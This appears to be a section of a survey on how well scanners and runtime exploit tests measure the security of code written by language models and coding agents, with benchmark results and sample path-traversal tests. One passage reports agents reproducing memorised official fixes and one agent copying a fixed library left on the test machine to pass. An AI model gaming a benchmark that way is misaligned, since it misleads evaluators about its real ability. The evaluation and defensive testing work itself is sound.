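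In one set of 1,140 programs that model wrote using SafeCoder, a method for safer generation, CodeQL flagged about 14, Bearer about 395 and Bandit about 287 (scores of 98.8%, 65.4% and 74.8%). Bearer's most common alert, raised 200 times, was for broken or risky cryptography (CWE-327). Many of these alerts may be false alarms, because a weak hash function is a vulnerability only if something relies on it for protection. CodeQL probably flagged so few programs because BigCodeBench's single-function tasks lack remote inputs.

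The scanners also gave conflicting results about which methods make code safer. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, which uses a scanner such as Bandit to find flaws and rewrites the prompt until the scanner finds none. With GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, PromSec raised the share of secure programs from 64.0% to 68.6% as measured by Bearer, but the share fell from 74.8% to 74.5% with Bandit and stayed at 99.0% with CodeQL. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec made the code of two other models safer by Bandit's count and less safe by Bearer's. This pattern would be expected if PromSec tailored code to Bandit's checks, although the GPT-4o result does not fit this explanation.

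Dai and colleagues checked a random sample of programs by hand to see which scanner was right. The model Mistral, hardened with a method called SVEN, had written the programs for SecCodePLT+ tasks. The paper's text gives the sample size as 44, but every row of the results adds up to 42. The reviewers judged 21 of the 42 programs vulnerable.

| Scanner | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) | Verdicts that match the reviewers' |
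|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 23 of 42 (55%) |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 22 of 42 (52%) |

CodeQL's high scores thus came mostly from missed vulnerabilities. Bearer found more of the vulnerable programs than the other two scanners, but 6 of its 15 flags were wrong. All three scanners agreed with the human reviewers close to 50% of the time, as would a tool that flags nothing on this sample. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at about 3% to 29% for CodeQL and 24% to 63% for Bearer.

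The labels are also somewhat uncertain. At least two of the researchers examined each case, but they appear to define vulnerabilities broadly. They counted the backup-script function in the previous section as a miss by CodeQL, although it is probably not vulnerable. If they applied the same standard to the sample, some of the 19 misses are not real misses. Many of the programs may also not have worked. GPT-4o, a stronger model than Mistral, passed all unit tests on only 8.7% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks.

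Scanners' results differ partly because they cover different weaknesses. *PurpCode* (2025), which trains models to write safer code, compared CodeQL with Amazon's scanner CodeGuru on generated code. CodeGuru identified 11 of 25 critical CWEs, while CodeQL identified only 4. A manual analysis also found false positives among CodeQL's most common alerts. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a comparison of several models, CodeQL again covered only some of the Top 25 weaknesses the study was meant to measure.

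### Why some studies find high agreement

Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*. They manually inspected 315 Python programs that three GPT models wrote for 15 tasks, using seven prompts. Bandit agreed with the manual analysis at a weighted kappa of 0.87, a measure that gives partial credit for close verdicts. For CodeQL on 49 C programs, the weighted kappa was 0.82. The tasks came from LLMSecEval, one of the two benchmarks that Firouzi and Ghafari used, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies.

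The procedure favoured agreement between the reviewers and the scanner. The reviewers first read the code without seeing the scanner's results and listed any of the benchmark's 18 weaknesses they found. They then looked at the scanner's alerts about other weaknesses and added the ones they accepted to their list before computing the kappa.

Suppose the reviewers list 10 weaknesses, and Bandit reports 6 of those plus 6 others of types not on the reviewers' checklist. An independent comparison would show 6 matches and 10 differences. If the reviewers accept the 6 extra alerts and add them to their list, there are 12 matches and 4 differences. Such additions probably raised the measured agreement a lot here, because two of Bandit's four most common alert types, code injection (CWE-94) and predictable random numbers (CWE-330), were not among the 18 types on the checklist.

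The reviewers' criterion was also similar to a scanner rule. They flagged a program if it lacked the protection MITRE recommends for a weakness or closely resembled MITRE's example of vulnerable code. A person who applies such a checklist will tend to agree with a tool that does the same, and both may fail to notice that a protection is present but faulty. Tony and colleagues claim only that Bandit is reliable enough to compare prompts, and acknowledge that it may have missed some weaknesses.

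Their data support that narrower claim when the difference between prompts is large. Asking GPT-4 to criticise and revise its code cut Bandit's alerts from 0.76 to 0.27 per program and CodeQL's from 0.63 to 0.34. This prompt produced the fewest alerts for GPT-4 under both tools, though the size of the reduction differed. For the older GPT-3, the differences between prompts were smaller, and the best prompt depended on the tool. Bandit raised the fewest alerts when the prompt named protections against a specific weakness, and CodeQL when the prompt only added the word "secure".

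The revision step may also help explain the low recall in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, where every program had gone through it. In Tony and colleagues' experiment, revision reduced Bandit's alerts about code injection from 54 to 3 for GPT-4. Most of these alerts concerned web applications left in debug mode. Alerts about operating-system commands stayed at 20. If GPT-4o responded in the same way, it had already removed many of the flaws that match a simple pattern, and scanners would have higher recall on code that no model has revised.

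Reviewers who look only at flagged code also report better results for scanners. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), an expert audited alerts on a random sample of generated projects and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's, well above the 67% and 52% in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. The expert could confirm an alert about any weakness, whereas the students in Firouzi and Ghafari's study considered only the target weakness. The expert also started from the alert and decided whether the code violated the CWE definition, and reviewers who know why code was flagged may be more inclined to agree. The audit can't measure recall because nobody reviewed the code that the scanners didn't flag.

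### Queries written for a known weakness

Sun and colleagues used CodeQL differently and found it far more accurate. For each prompt, they ran only the queries for the weakness it targeted, from a set of 41. Of these, 29 were official CodeQL queries, and researchers had written the other 12 for particular prompts in earlier benchmarks. Sun and colleagues inspected 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged, and found that it was right on 37. It raised one false alarm and missed two vulnerable programs, for a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%.

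The balanced sample makes CodeQL's recall look higher than it would be in ordinary use. Of the 20 programs in the sample that CodeQL did not flag, 2 (10%) were vulnerable. But in the main experiment, CodeQL passed about 71% of the programs from unmodified models. Out of 100 such programs, it would flag 29, of which about 28 would be vulnerable, and miss about 7 vulnerable programs among the other 71, giving a recall of about 80%. This estimate is rough because only 20 unflagged programs were checked, and the true share of unflagged programs that are vulnerable could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

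Even 80% is more than twice the recall that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for CodeQL. One reason is that the author of a purpose-written query knows the program in advance. The prompt fixes the imports, the variables and often the dangerous operation, so the query only has to recognise the few ways in which a model might complete it. Consider a C program that requests memory and then uses it:

```c
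person *p = malloc(sizeof(person));
p->status = 0;
```

If no memory is available, `malloc` returns a null pointer, and the second line typically crashes the program. If every completion starts from the first line, a query only has to check whether the code compares `p` with null before using it. A default rule, however, has to work on any project. Some projects request memory through a helper function that never returns null, and others make the check inside a macro or another function. A rule that ignored these cases would produce many false alarms, so people who write default rules often accept fewer alerts.

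Purpose-written queries also benefit from correction. Manual inspection of the queries' results for the original benchmark found one false positive and one false negative, which the CodeQL team fixed after they were reported. Sun and colleagues used the corrected queries, which still produced errors. One of the two misses followed the pattern of the `malloc` example. The false alarm concerned code that writes a number between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, into a 100-character buffer, where an overflow is impossible.

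Work on Java points to the same advantage. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) ran CodeQL's extended security rules on projects with 167 known vulnerabilities and studied why alerts were wrong. Refined queries removed 409 of 500 false positives that the researchers reviewed and kept 7 of the 8 correct alerts. The code was not generated, but tailoring queries to generated code is likely to take similar effort, because many refinements fit only the project they were written for.

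High agreement with human reviewers on a benchmark with tuned queries does not show that the same scanner would agree as often with default rules on new tasks. Tuned queries also check only for the weakness that the prompt was designed to elicit.

### Other languages, larger programs and newer models

Most of the hand-checked evidence comes from short Python programs. For C and C++, *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran CodeQL and Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, on code from ten models. The tools gave different results, which the study attributes to their different query sets, but without human labels it can't show which was more accurate. Tony and colleagues' 49 C programs and Sun and colleagues' sample suggest that scanners and reviewers agree well on C code under the favourable conditions already described.

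Results on human-written C and C++ are much worse. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) ran five static analysers on programs with 112 known bugs. The tools produced 44,231 reports, of which 424 were relevant to the known bugs. Two researchers read these 424 and confirmed that 35 matched a known bug. Together, the tools detected 12 of the 112 bugs, a recall of 11%.

The gap between 11% and 90% is probably due more to the programs than to the language. A completion of a few lines has one likely flaw in a known place, whereas the known bugs were in existing programs, where the cause of a flaw may be far from the line that fails. Generated code increasingly resembles those programs, as models write whole applications instead of single functions. When Lunghi and colleagues used live attacks as the reference standard, Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of one model's exploitable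 web applications.

These findings may not hold for newer models, because Firouzi and Ghafari, Dai and colleagues, Tony and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all took their hand-checked programs from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may avoid more of the textbook patterns that scanners have rules for, such as debug mode and hard-coded passwords. If so, a larger share of the remaining vulnerabilities will be partial or missing checks. Flag rates would then fall faster than the true rate of vulnerable code, and a benchmark that relies on a scanner would overstate the improvement.

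## How do runtime tests show that generated code is insecure?

Runtime tests attack the running program and check for a sign that the attack worked. They differ in where the inputs come from and what counts as a sign. Some use attacks that an expert wrote for one task, while general tools generate inputs automatically or send the same attacks to every program.

### An exploit test for the file endpoint

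The path traversal in `get_file` is easy to test because a successful attack returns something the attacker should not have. The test below writes a secret to a file outside the upload folder and tries to fetch it. `server` stands for helper code that starts the application, creates accounts and writes to the server's disk. `fetch` returns the text of the reply.

```python
def test_path_traversal(server):
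    marker = secrets.token_hex(16)
    server.write_file("/srv/secret.txt", marker)
    alice = server.new_user("alice")
    alice.upload("notes.txt", "hello")
    assert alice.fetch("notes.txt") == "hello"
    for name in ["../secret.txt", "/srv/secret.txt"]:
        assert marker not in alice.fetch(name)
```

1. The test writes a random string to `/srv/secret.txt`, one level above the upload folder.
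2. It creates an account and logs in, because the endpoint refuses anonymous requests.
3. It uploads an ordinary file and fetches it again. A failure here means that the application is broken, which is not a security finding.
4. It requests the secret by a climbing path and by its full path, and searches each reply for the random string.

With `get_file`, the server joins `../secret.txt` to the upload folder, opens `/srv/secret.txt` and returns the string, so the test fails and the program counts as vulnerable. This verdict is reliable because the string is random, and a secure program could not return it by accident. A status code would be weaker evidence, because some applications return "200 OK" with an error message. The test also works however the program blocks the attack, whether it rejects the request or looks for `secret.txt` inside the upload folder.

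Catching the missing ownership check takes another test, with two accounts:

```python
def test_other_users_file(server):
    alice, bob = server.new_user("alice"), server.new_user("bob")
    marker = secrets.token_hex(16)
    alice.upload("alice-payslip.txt", marker)
    assert marker in alice.fetch("alice-payslip.txt")
    assert marker not in bob.fetch("alice-payslip.txt")
```

The test is short, but someone has to think to write it. Its last line would fail on a correct program for sharing documents, so the test contains a policy, like the custom query for `owns_file` described earlier. Unlike the query, the test doesn't depend on how a program records ownership, so it works unchanged on 100 versions that each record it differently.

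### Tests written for one task

Some benchmarks use security unit tests, which call a generated function directly, without a server. One is CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as having an insecure implementation, a secure reference solution and unit tests. For a function that builds a file path, a test could pass in `../secret.txt` and check that the result stays inside the intended folder.

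CWEval also has functional tests and security tests for each task. *MACGen* (2026), which uses CWEval to evaluate a system of cooperating models, notes that each task's security tests focus on triggering a single vulnerability, so a program that passes may contain other flaws.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whole applications. A model must implement 28 scenarios in each of 14 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Functional tests send ordinary requests to the finished server, and then exploits written by experts attack it. Because the exploits use the web interface, the same attack can work on programs in different languages. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) explains that benchmarks of this kind report a vulnerability when the program's behaviour matches it, for example when an SQL injection makes the program lose data.

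In BaxBench's first published results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of tasks. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Models did worse with less popular frameworks. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since o1 dates from 2024.

### Fuzzers and general scanners

Fuzzers generate large numbers of inputs, and many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and vary them further. For C and C++, testers often add a memory sanitizer, because a memory error may have no visible effect.

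In the loop used earlier to explain model checking, `n = 4` causes a write just past the end of the array, and the program may keep running without an error. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, surrounds arrays with forbidden zones and checks whether memory accesses fall inside them. When the fuzzer tries `n = 4`, the write lands in a forbidden zone, and the sanitizer stops the program and reports the line. AddressSanitizer can miss a write that jumps over the zone and lands in other valid memory.

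Benchmarks can use a sanitizer without a fuzzer if they already have an input that triggers the flaw. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of code written inside existing projects, replays a known attack on each generated program. A sanitizer report can show that the attack succeeded for memory flaws, while for web flaws the evidence can be an action that the attacker had no permission to take.

Schemathesis fuzzes web interfaces. It reads an OpenAPI schema, which is a machine-readable description of the interface, and generates requests that follow or violate that description. It then checks general properties of the replies, such as whether they have the documented form and whether the server returns an internal error (status 500).

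Schemathesis would quickly report a failure on `get_file`, because `send_file` raises an error when a file doesn't exist, and Flask turns that error into a status 500. This is a bug, but it gives an attacker nothing useful. A request for `../../etc/passwd`, however, returns a file with status 200, which matches the schema. Even if Schemathesis happened to send that request, its general checks would pass, as they would when Bob fetches Alice's payslip.

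Dynamic scanners have built-in attacks. ZAP, formerly called OWASP ZAP, crawls a running site to find pages and parameters, sends known attack strings to each parameter, and searches the replies for signs that an attack worked. To test for path traversal, it requests files such as `/etc/passwd` and looks for their typical contents. ZAP would probably catch the path traversal in `get_file` if it had a working login and found the `name` parameter. A back end without web pages has no links to crawl, so the tester has to supply the API schema. To find the missing ownership check, the tester would also have to set up both accounts and specify what each may see.

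### Scores of current models and coding agents

Newer benchmarks test coding agents, models that can read a project's files, run commands and revise their own code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 features that human developers had first written with a vulnerability, which they later fixed. The researchers removed each feature from its project and asked agents to write it again. Most of the security tests come from the developers' fixes.

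Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. Its version has 200 tasks from 108 Python projects, according to its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported the highest score so far in September 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came just behind.

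*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 vulnerabilities from real software, across seven programming languages, and turns each into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Of the six agents tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, producing code that was both secure and functional 25.1% of the time. The others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. No agent produced secure, functional code on all three tasks for more than 12% of the vulnerabilities.

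The table compares these scores with recent results from Lunghi and colleagues on BaxBench's Python tasks and on SecEvalPlus, which is part of CodeSecEval.

| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, 84 Python tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 65.9% | 38.9% | 59% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 82.6% | 31.4% | 38% |
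| SusVibes, original version | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs version | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs version | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| LSCBench | Claude Fable 5 | 73.6–91.3% (range for six agents) | 25.1% | 27–34% |

Agents have improved on SusVibes, with scores rising from 11.8% to 37.4%, although the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. When Endor Labs ran Claude 4 Sonnet on its own version of the benchmark, with the same agent software as Zhao and colleagues, 7.8% of the solutions were both secure and functional. More than half of the working solutions from Fable 5.1 still failed the security tests.

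None of these figures estimates how much generated code is insecure in everyday use. The SusVibes tasks cover places where human developers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and long fixes when choosing public vulnerabilities. Many everyday programming tasks offer fewer chances to introduce a vulnerability.

Scores on public vulnerabilities also depend on what a model has memorised. An earlier article, *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), reports that agents often reproduced the official fix, sometimes including its comments word for word. One agent copied a fixed version of the library that was still on the test machine. The league now counts such solutions as failures. This lowers the secure-and-functional rate of Claude Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4% and that of Fable 5.1 from 41.3% to 37.4%, which moves Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5 at the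 top of the ranking.

A program is no less secure because the model memorised its fix. Excluding such programs makes sense when estimating how well a model would handle a new vulnerability, but the lower score understates how many of the submitted programs passed the security tests.

### Why vulnerable programs pass

Even when the server starts, an attack may never reach the vulnerable code. If the test account has the wrong password, for example, every request ends at the login page. A dynamic scanner can then report no vulnerabilities after testing little more than the login form. The upload in step 3 of the exploit test guards against this by showing that an ordinary request works.

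Testing software sometimes changes an attack so that it no longer works. Many web clients resolve `..` in a URL path before sending the request, so a request for `/files/../secret.txt` is sent as `/secret.txt` and never reaches the file endpoint. The example avoids this by passing the file name as a parameter, where clients leave `..` unchanged.

A weak defence can also stop the particular attacks in a test but not others. Suppose a model adds this line to `get_file`:

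```python
name = name.replace("../", "").lstrip("/")
```

The program removes every "../" and any slash at the start, so both requests in the exploit test fail and the program passes. But a request for `....//secret.txt` still works, because removing the "../" in the middle leaves `../secret.txt`. The test catches this flaw only if it includes that variant. *A.S.E 2.0* adds three variants of each exploit, such as encoded versions, for 40 of its tasks. Security tests are often few. SusVibes averages 3.5 per task, compared with 66.9 functional tests.

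A runtime test that checks only the content of replies will miss flaws that affect only their timing. In one SusVibes task, an agent rewrote the password check in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version runs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version skipped this step and returned immediately. An attacker who times the replies could use the difference to find out which usernames exist.

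Flaws that depend on concurrency appear only when requests overlap. Suppose the file application gives each user 100 MB of storage. For each upload, it reads how much space the user has taken, checks that the new file fits, and saves the file. If a user sends two 60 MB files one after the other, the application correctly rejects the second. If both arrive at once, both checks may run before either file is saved, and the user ends up with 120 MB.

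A test for this flaw has to send overlapping requests many times, because the result depends on timing. If one attempt exposes the flaw with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.05$ of triggering the flaw, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of finding it, and about 90 are needed for a 99% chance. The same test can therefore find the flaw in one run and miss it in another.

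*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) makes the uncertainty explicit by allowing more verdicts than "vulnerable" and "secure". A language model read Python programs from three security datasets and listed suspected weaknesses, then an agent wrote and ran exploits for each one. Of 394 suspected weaknesses, the agent confirmed 120, partly confirmed 20, failed to trigger 208, and could not reliably test the other 46. It confirmed 7 of the 35 suspected path traversal weaknesses. Pourleyli and colleagues don't treat the 208 as false alarms, since another exploit or a different set-up might have worked.

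Mistakes in scoring can also hide a vulnerability that a test has found. Endor Labs' league originally compared the number of failed tests with the expected number. For a task from the image library Pillow, this rule allowed three functional failures and the solution had two failures, so the league recorded it as secure. However, Compagna found that one of the two failed tests was the task's only new security test. The same rule marked some solutions as insecure even though they had passed their security tests.

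### Why secure programs fail

A failed security test doesn't always prove a vulnerability, because the error it reveals may not matter to an attacker. For example, Flask catches the error behind the status 500 from `get_file` and continues to serve other users. A study that counted every such error as a vulnerability would flag many harmless bugs. An error is more serious if one request can stop the whole server, or if it comes from a write outside an array in C. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore counted a runtime exception as an exploit only if the exception was itself the weakness.

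Some supposed exploits demonstrate a property of the code without attacking anything. Pourleyli and colleagues' agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of predictable random numbers (CWE-338 and CWE-330), but they note that confirmation often meant only showing that the program used an ordinary random number generator. A scanner rule could show the same thing, and it would raise the same false alarm on the mock payment described earlier.

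The test environment can create failures too. The most common confirmed weakness in the same study was excessive use of resources (CWE-400), with 27 cases. The programs ran in containers (isolated environments) with a memory limit of 256 MB. A program that needs 300 MB for a large input would crash there but could run normally on most servers, so some of these cases may be due to the limit. Similarly, a test that treats a late reply as a successful attack can wrongly report one when the machine is slow. When the infrastructure fails, *A.S.E 2.0* runs the test again instead of recording a verdict.

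A test can also require behaviour that the task never specified. If the test for path traversal checked for status 403 ("forbidden") instead of searching for the planted secret, a secure program that returns 404 ("not found") would fail. Tests taken from real security fixes are prone to this problem because they were written for one particular solution. Zhao and colleagues checked all their security tests by hand and rewrote those that were tied to the original code.

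Some overly strict tests seem to have remained in the version that Endor Labs used. Compagna reports that the league leaves out tasks whose tests require details that nobody is likely to guess. Haynes counts 67 secure solutions for Fable 5.1, a rate of 37.4%, so the league scored 179 tasks and appears to have left out about 21 of the 200.

A failure is harder to classify when the missing behaviour is a security policy. The task descriptions in LSCBench never mention security, and Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. For example, a user might ask for a file endpoint without saying that the files are private. Wu and colleagues consider such requests realistic, since users often leave security decisions to the agent. A critic could reply that an agent can't follow a rule that appears in neither the request nor the surrounding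 code.

Both points can be right. If the files are private, an endpoint without an ownership check is vulnerable whatever the request said, so the test correctly fails the program. The failure also shows poor judgement by the model only if the model could have inferred that access should be limited to owners, for example from other endpoints in the project that check ownership.

### How benchmark authors check their tests

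The usual way to check a security test is to run it on programs already known to be secure or insecure. Each kind can reveal a different fault in the test.

| Program | Required result | Fault revealed by any other result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable code | Works, but fails the security tests | The attack does not trigger the flaw | Zhao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, *A.S.E 2.0* |
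| Code with the official fix | Works and passes the security tests | The tests reject a known solution | Zhao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, *A.S.E 2.0* |
| A different secure solution | Works and passes the security tests | The tests accept only one solution | *A.S.E 2.0* |
| Code that refuses every request | Fails the functional tests | Useless code can count as secure and working | *A.S.E 2.0* |
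| Vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments | Fails the security tests | The tests read the code's text instead of checking its behaviour | Wu and colleagues |

These checks found faults in *A.S.E 2.0*. The vulnerable and fixed versions gave the required results on all 145 tasks, but the alternative secure solution did so on only 143. Six tasks also needed stronger functional tests before code that refused every request failed on all of them.

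Wu and colleagues found worse problems in the tests that came with the public vulnerabilities they used. Many of these tests searched the source code for certain text, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comment. Their security experts, with help from a language model, rewrote all the tests so that each security test attacks the running program.

A test that passes all these checks detects the known attack and accepts known solutions, but it may miss other attacks on the same program. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), in which a language model writes new scenarios, functional tests and exploits, suggests that even experts leave gaps. Its tests agreed closely with BaxBench's expert-written ones, and its security tests were more thorough.

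### What the tests cost

Most of the human work goes into building the tests. Zhao and colleagues started with more than 20,000 security fixes and ended with 186 tasks, partly because they needed Python projects whose developers had changed the tests along with the code. They also had to recreate a working environment for each project, which they used an agent to do. For LSCBench, five security experts worked with a language model on 326 candidate vulnerabilities, and the benchmark includes 150 of them. *AutoBaxBuilder*, which more than doubled the size of BaxBench, could reduce this work.

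Running the tests takes much less effort than creating them, but each program still needs a separate environment. *A.S.E 2.0* starts a fresh container for every generated solution and allows two minutes each for the functional tests and the exploit. Agent benchmarks also require paying for code generation. According to Compagna, generating solutions to the 200 league tasks cost $672 with Fable 5.1 and about $1,116 with Opus 5.

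Writing a new exploit for every suspected flaw takes far more time and computation than scanning. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, Bandit and Semgrep scanned 1,355 programs in 77 seconds, or about 0.06 seconds each. The exploit agent took 18.2 hours and used 71.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to test 394 suspected weaknesses. It averaged about 166 seconds and 182,000 tokens per weakness, partly because it tested each one five times.

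Benchmark developers can write an exploit once and run it against the code from every model they test. A team with a single generated application gets a similar benefit only if it reuses its tests whenever the code changes. Stock attacks from a tool like ZAP take less work to set up, but a test for the missing ownership check still needs someone who knows which files are private.

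## What do runtime tests reveal about code that scanners passed?

A program that raises no alert may still contain a flaw that no scanner rule describes. Lunghi and colleagues measured how often scanners miss such flaws in programs that three models wrote for SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and RiskyPy. They kept only the programs that worked, ran Semgrep and Bandit on them, and compared the alerts with each benchmark's own security assessment.

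### Alerts and independent verdicts on the same programs

In the table below, a program counts as flagged if either scanner raised an alert. The reference verdicts come from security tests on SecEvalPlus, live exploits on BaxBench and a model judge on RiskyPy. The judge reads the code without running it, so only SecEvalPlus and BaxBench provide runtime evidence.

| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure (prevalence) | Recall | Precision |
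|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.3% | 80.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.6% | 83.3% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |
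| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 81.0% | 61.2% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

The table omits Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench because only 12 of its applications worked. The counts for the other two models combine three runs of the same tasks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated programs would.

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed almost all the insecure programs. Of DeepSeek's 347 working programs, 215 failed a security test, and the scanners flagged 9 of those 215. Lunghi and colleagues explain that many of the weaknesses the benchmark targets have no pattern in the text for a rule to match. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes 140 tasks, ten for each of 14 types of weakness. Some of these weaknesses do have a pattern that a rule can match. One example is command injection through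 a call that passes text to the system shell, a standard target for scanner rules.

### Could the tests be too strict?

Some of the 206 missed programs may not be vulnerable. The full CodeSecEval benchmark, which includes SecEvalPlus, averages 4.66 security tests per task, and a program that fails any one of them counts as insecure. One CodeSecEval task is to write a function that reads data from a web request and handles missing or invalid input. A function that raises an error on an empty request would fail a test for this, but a scanner shouldn't be expected to flag it, because the error might only end the sender's own request.

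Security tests also differ in how closely they check for harm. Wu and colleagues examined a file-deletion test in SALLM, another benchmark of generated code, and found that it checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists. The test could therefore fail a program that protects the file but prints a different message, or pass one that deletes the file and prints the expected message. A path traversal test in CWEval instead creates real files, runs the program and checks the content it returns.

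Strict tests can't explain most of the gap on SecEvalPlus, though. If half of DeepSeek's 215 failures were harmless and all nine flagged programs were truly vulnerable, recall would rise from 4% to about 8%. If four in five failures were harmless, recall would still be only 21% (9 of 43).

### When an alert and an exploit concern different flaws

BaxBench uses a stricter definition of an insecure program, which requires an attack on the running application to succeed. The counts below come from the published rates for DeepSeek.

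| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 35 | 57 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 63 | 109 |
| Total | 68 | 98 | 166 |

Of the 166 DeepSeek applications, the scanners flagged 57, and 22 of those were exploitable. A random selection of 57 would have included about 23. For Qwen2.5-72B, 17 of 25 flagged applications were exploitable, against about 15 expected by chance. These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the scanners' precision on DeepSeek's applications runs from about 27% to 52%, so a modest benefit from the alerts remains possible.

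The alerts probably carried so little information mainly because most of them came from the Semgrep rule against the listen address that BaxBench requires. That address is unrelated to whether an application handles file names or passwords safely. When Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep during generation, this rule interrupted 78 of DeepSeek's programs. When the model wrote its 252 applications without such guidance, Semgrep flagged 86 of them in total, so the address rule probably accounts for most of these flags.

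This also means that the recall of 32.4% is probably too high, since Lunghi and colleagues did not match alerts to exploits. Suppose `get_file` runs in an application that listens on all addresses. If Semgrep flags the address and an exploit succeeds through path traversal, the application counts as a true positive, even though Semgrep missed the path traversal. The opposite error is also possible, because some of the 35 flagged applications in which every exploit failed may have a real flaw that the exploits did not test.

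### Why RiskyPy gives high recall

Recall reached 80% to 94% on *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) because the set includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged GPT-4o-mini's answer. A language model first writes a task from one to three risky areas of programming, such as file access or database queries. A small model then has to solve the task, which removes tasks that are too hard, before GPT-4o-mini attempts it. If neither scanner flags GPT-4o-mini's answer, a model rewords the task to encourage riskier choices and tries again.

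The filter favours tasks on which other models also trigger alerts. Among programs from two small test models, 27% to 30% raised no Bandit alert on tasks that had failed the difficulty check and so never reached the scanner check, compared with only 5% to 10% on the tasks that remained. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues warn that the set may be biased towards what the two scanners detect, and note that missing authorization (CWE-862) never appears among the alerts. A task whose only likely flaw was the missing ownership check in `get_file` would be excluded from the benchmark.

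The scanners flagged nearly every RiskyPy program, including 99 of DeepSeek's 115 working programs that the judge considered secure. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with human experts' labels, so these counts are less certain than the exploit results.

All of these results come from Semgrep and Bandit. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares CodeQL's alerts with test results on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five languages. CodeQL flagged 34% of the cases that the tests classified as insecure and 18% of the secure ones. With about 52% of the cases insecure, these rates imply a precision of about 67%. CodeQL's alerts were therefore informative, but it missed two thirds of the insecure cases, as it did against Firouzi and Ghafari's human labels.

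### Attacks on files without alerts

Pourleyli and colleagues tested whether files that scanners had passed could be exploited. They started with 1,355 Python files and removed every file on which Bandit or Semgrep raised any alert, leaving 654. In these files, the model GPT-5.4-nano listed the 394 suspected weaknesses mentioned in the previous section and then tried to exploit them. The researchers counted a suspected weakness if the model reported it in at least three of five readings of the file, and considered it confirmed if at least three of five attempts demonstrated it.

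The exploits confirmed at least one weakness in 83 of the 654 files (12.7%), or 95 files (14.5%) counting partly confirmed cases. The model identified a possible weakness in only 235 files, and no exploits were run on the other 419, so neither percentage measures the share of alert-free files that are vulnerable.

The result also depends heavily on which code they tested.

| Dataset | Files | Content | Suspected weaknesses | Confirmed |
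|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 810 | Adversarial scenarios for testing coding agents | 315 | 106 (34%) |
| CyberNative | 424 | Vulnerable code from a language model | 42 | 12 (29%) |
| SecurityEval | 121 | Hand-curated security tasks | 37 | 2 (5%) |

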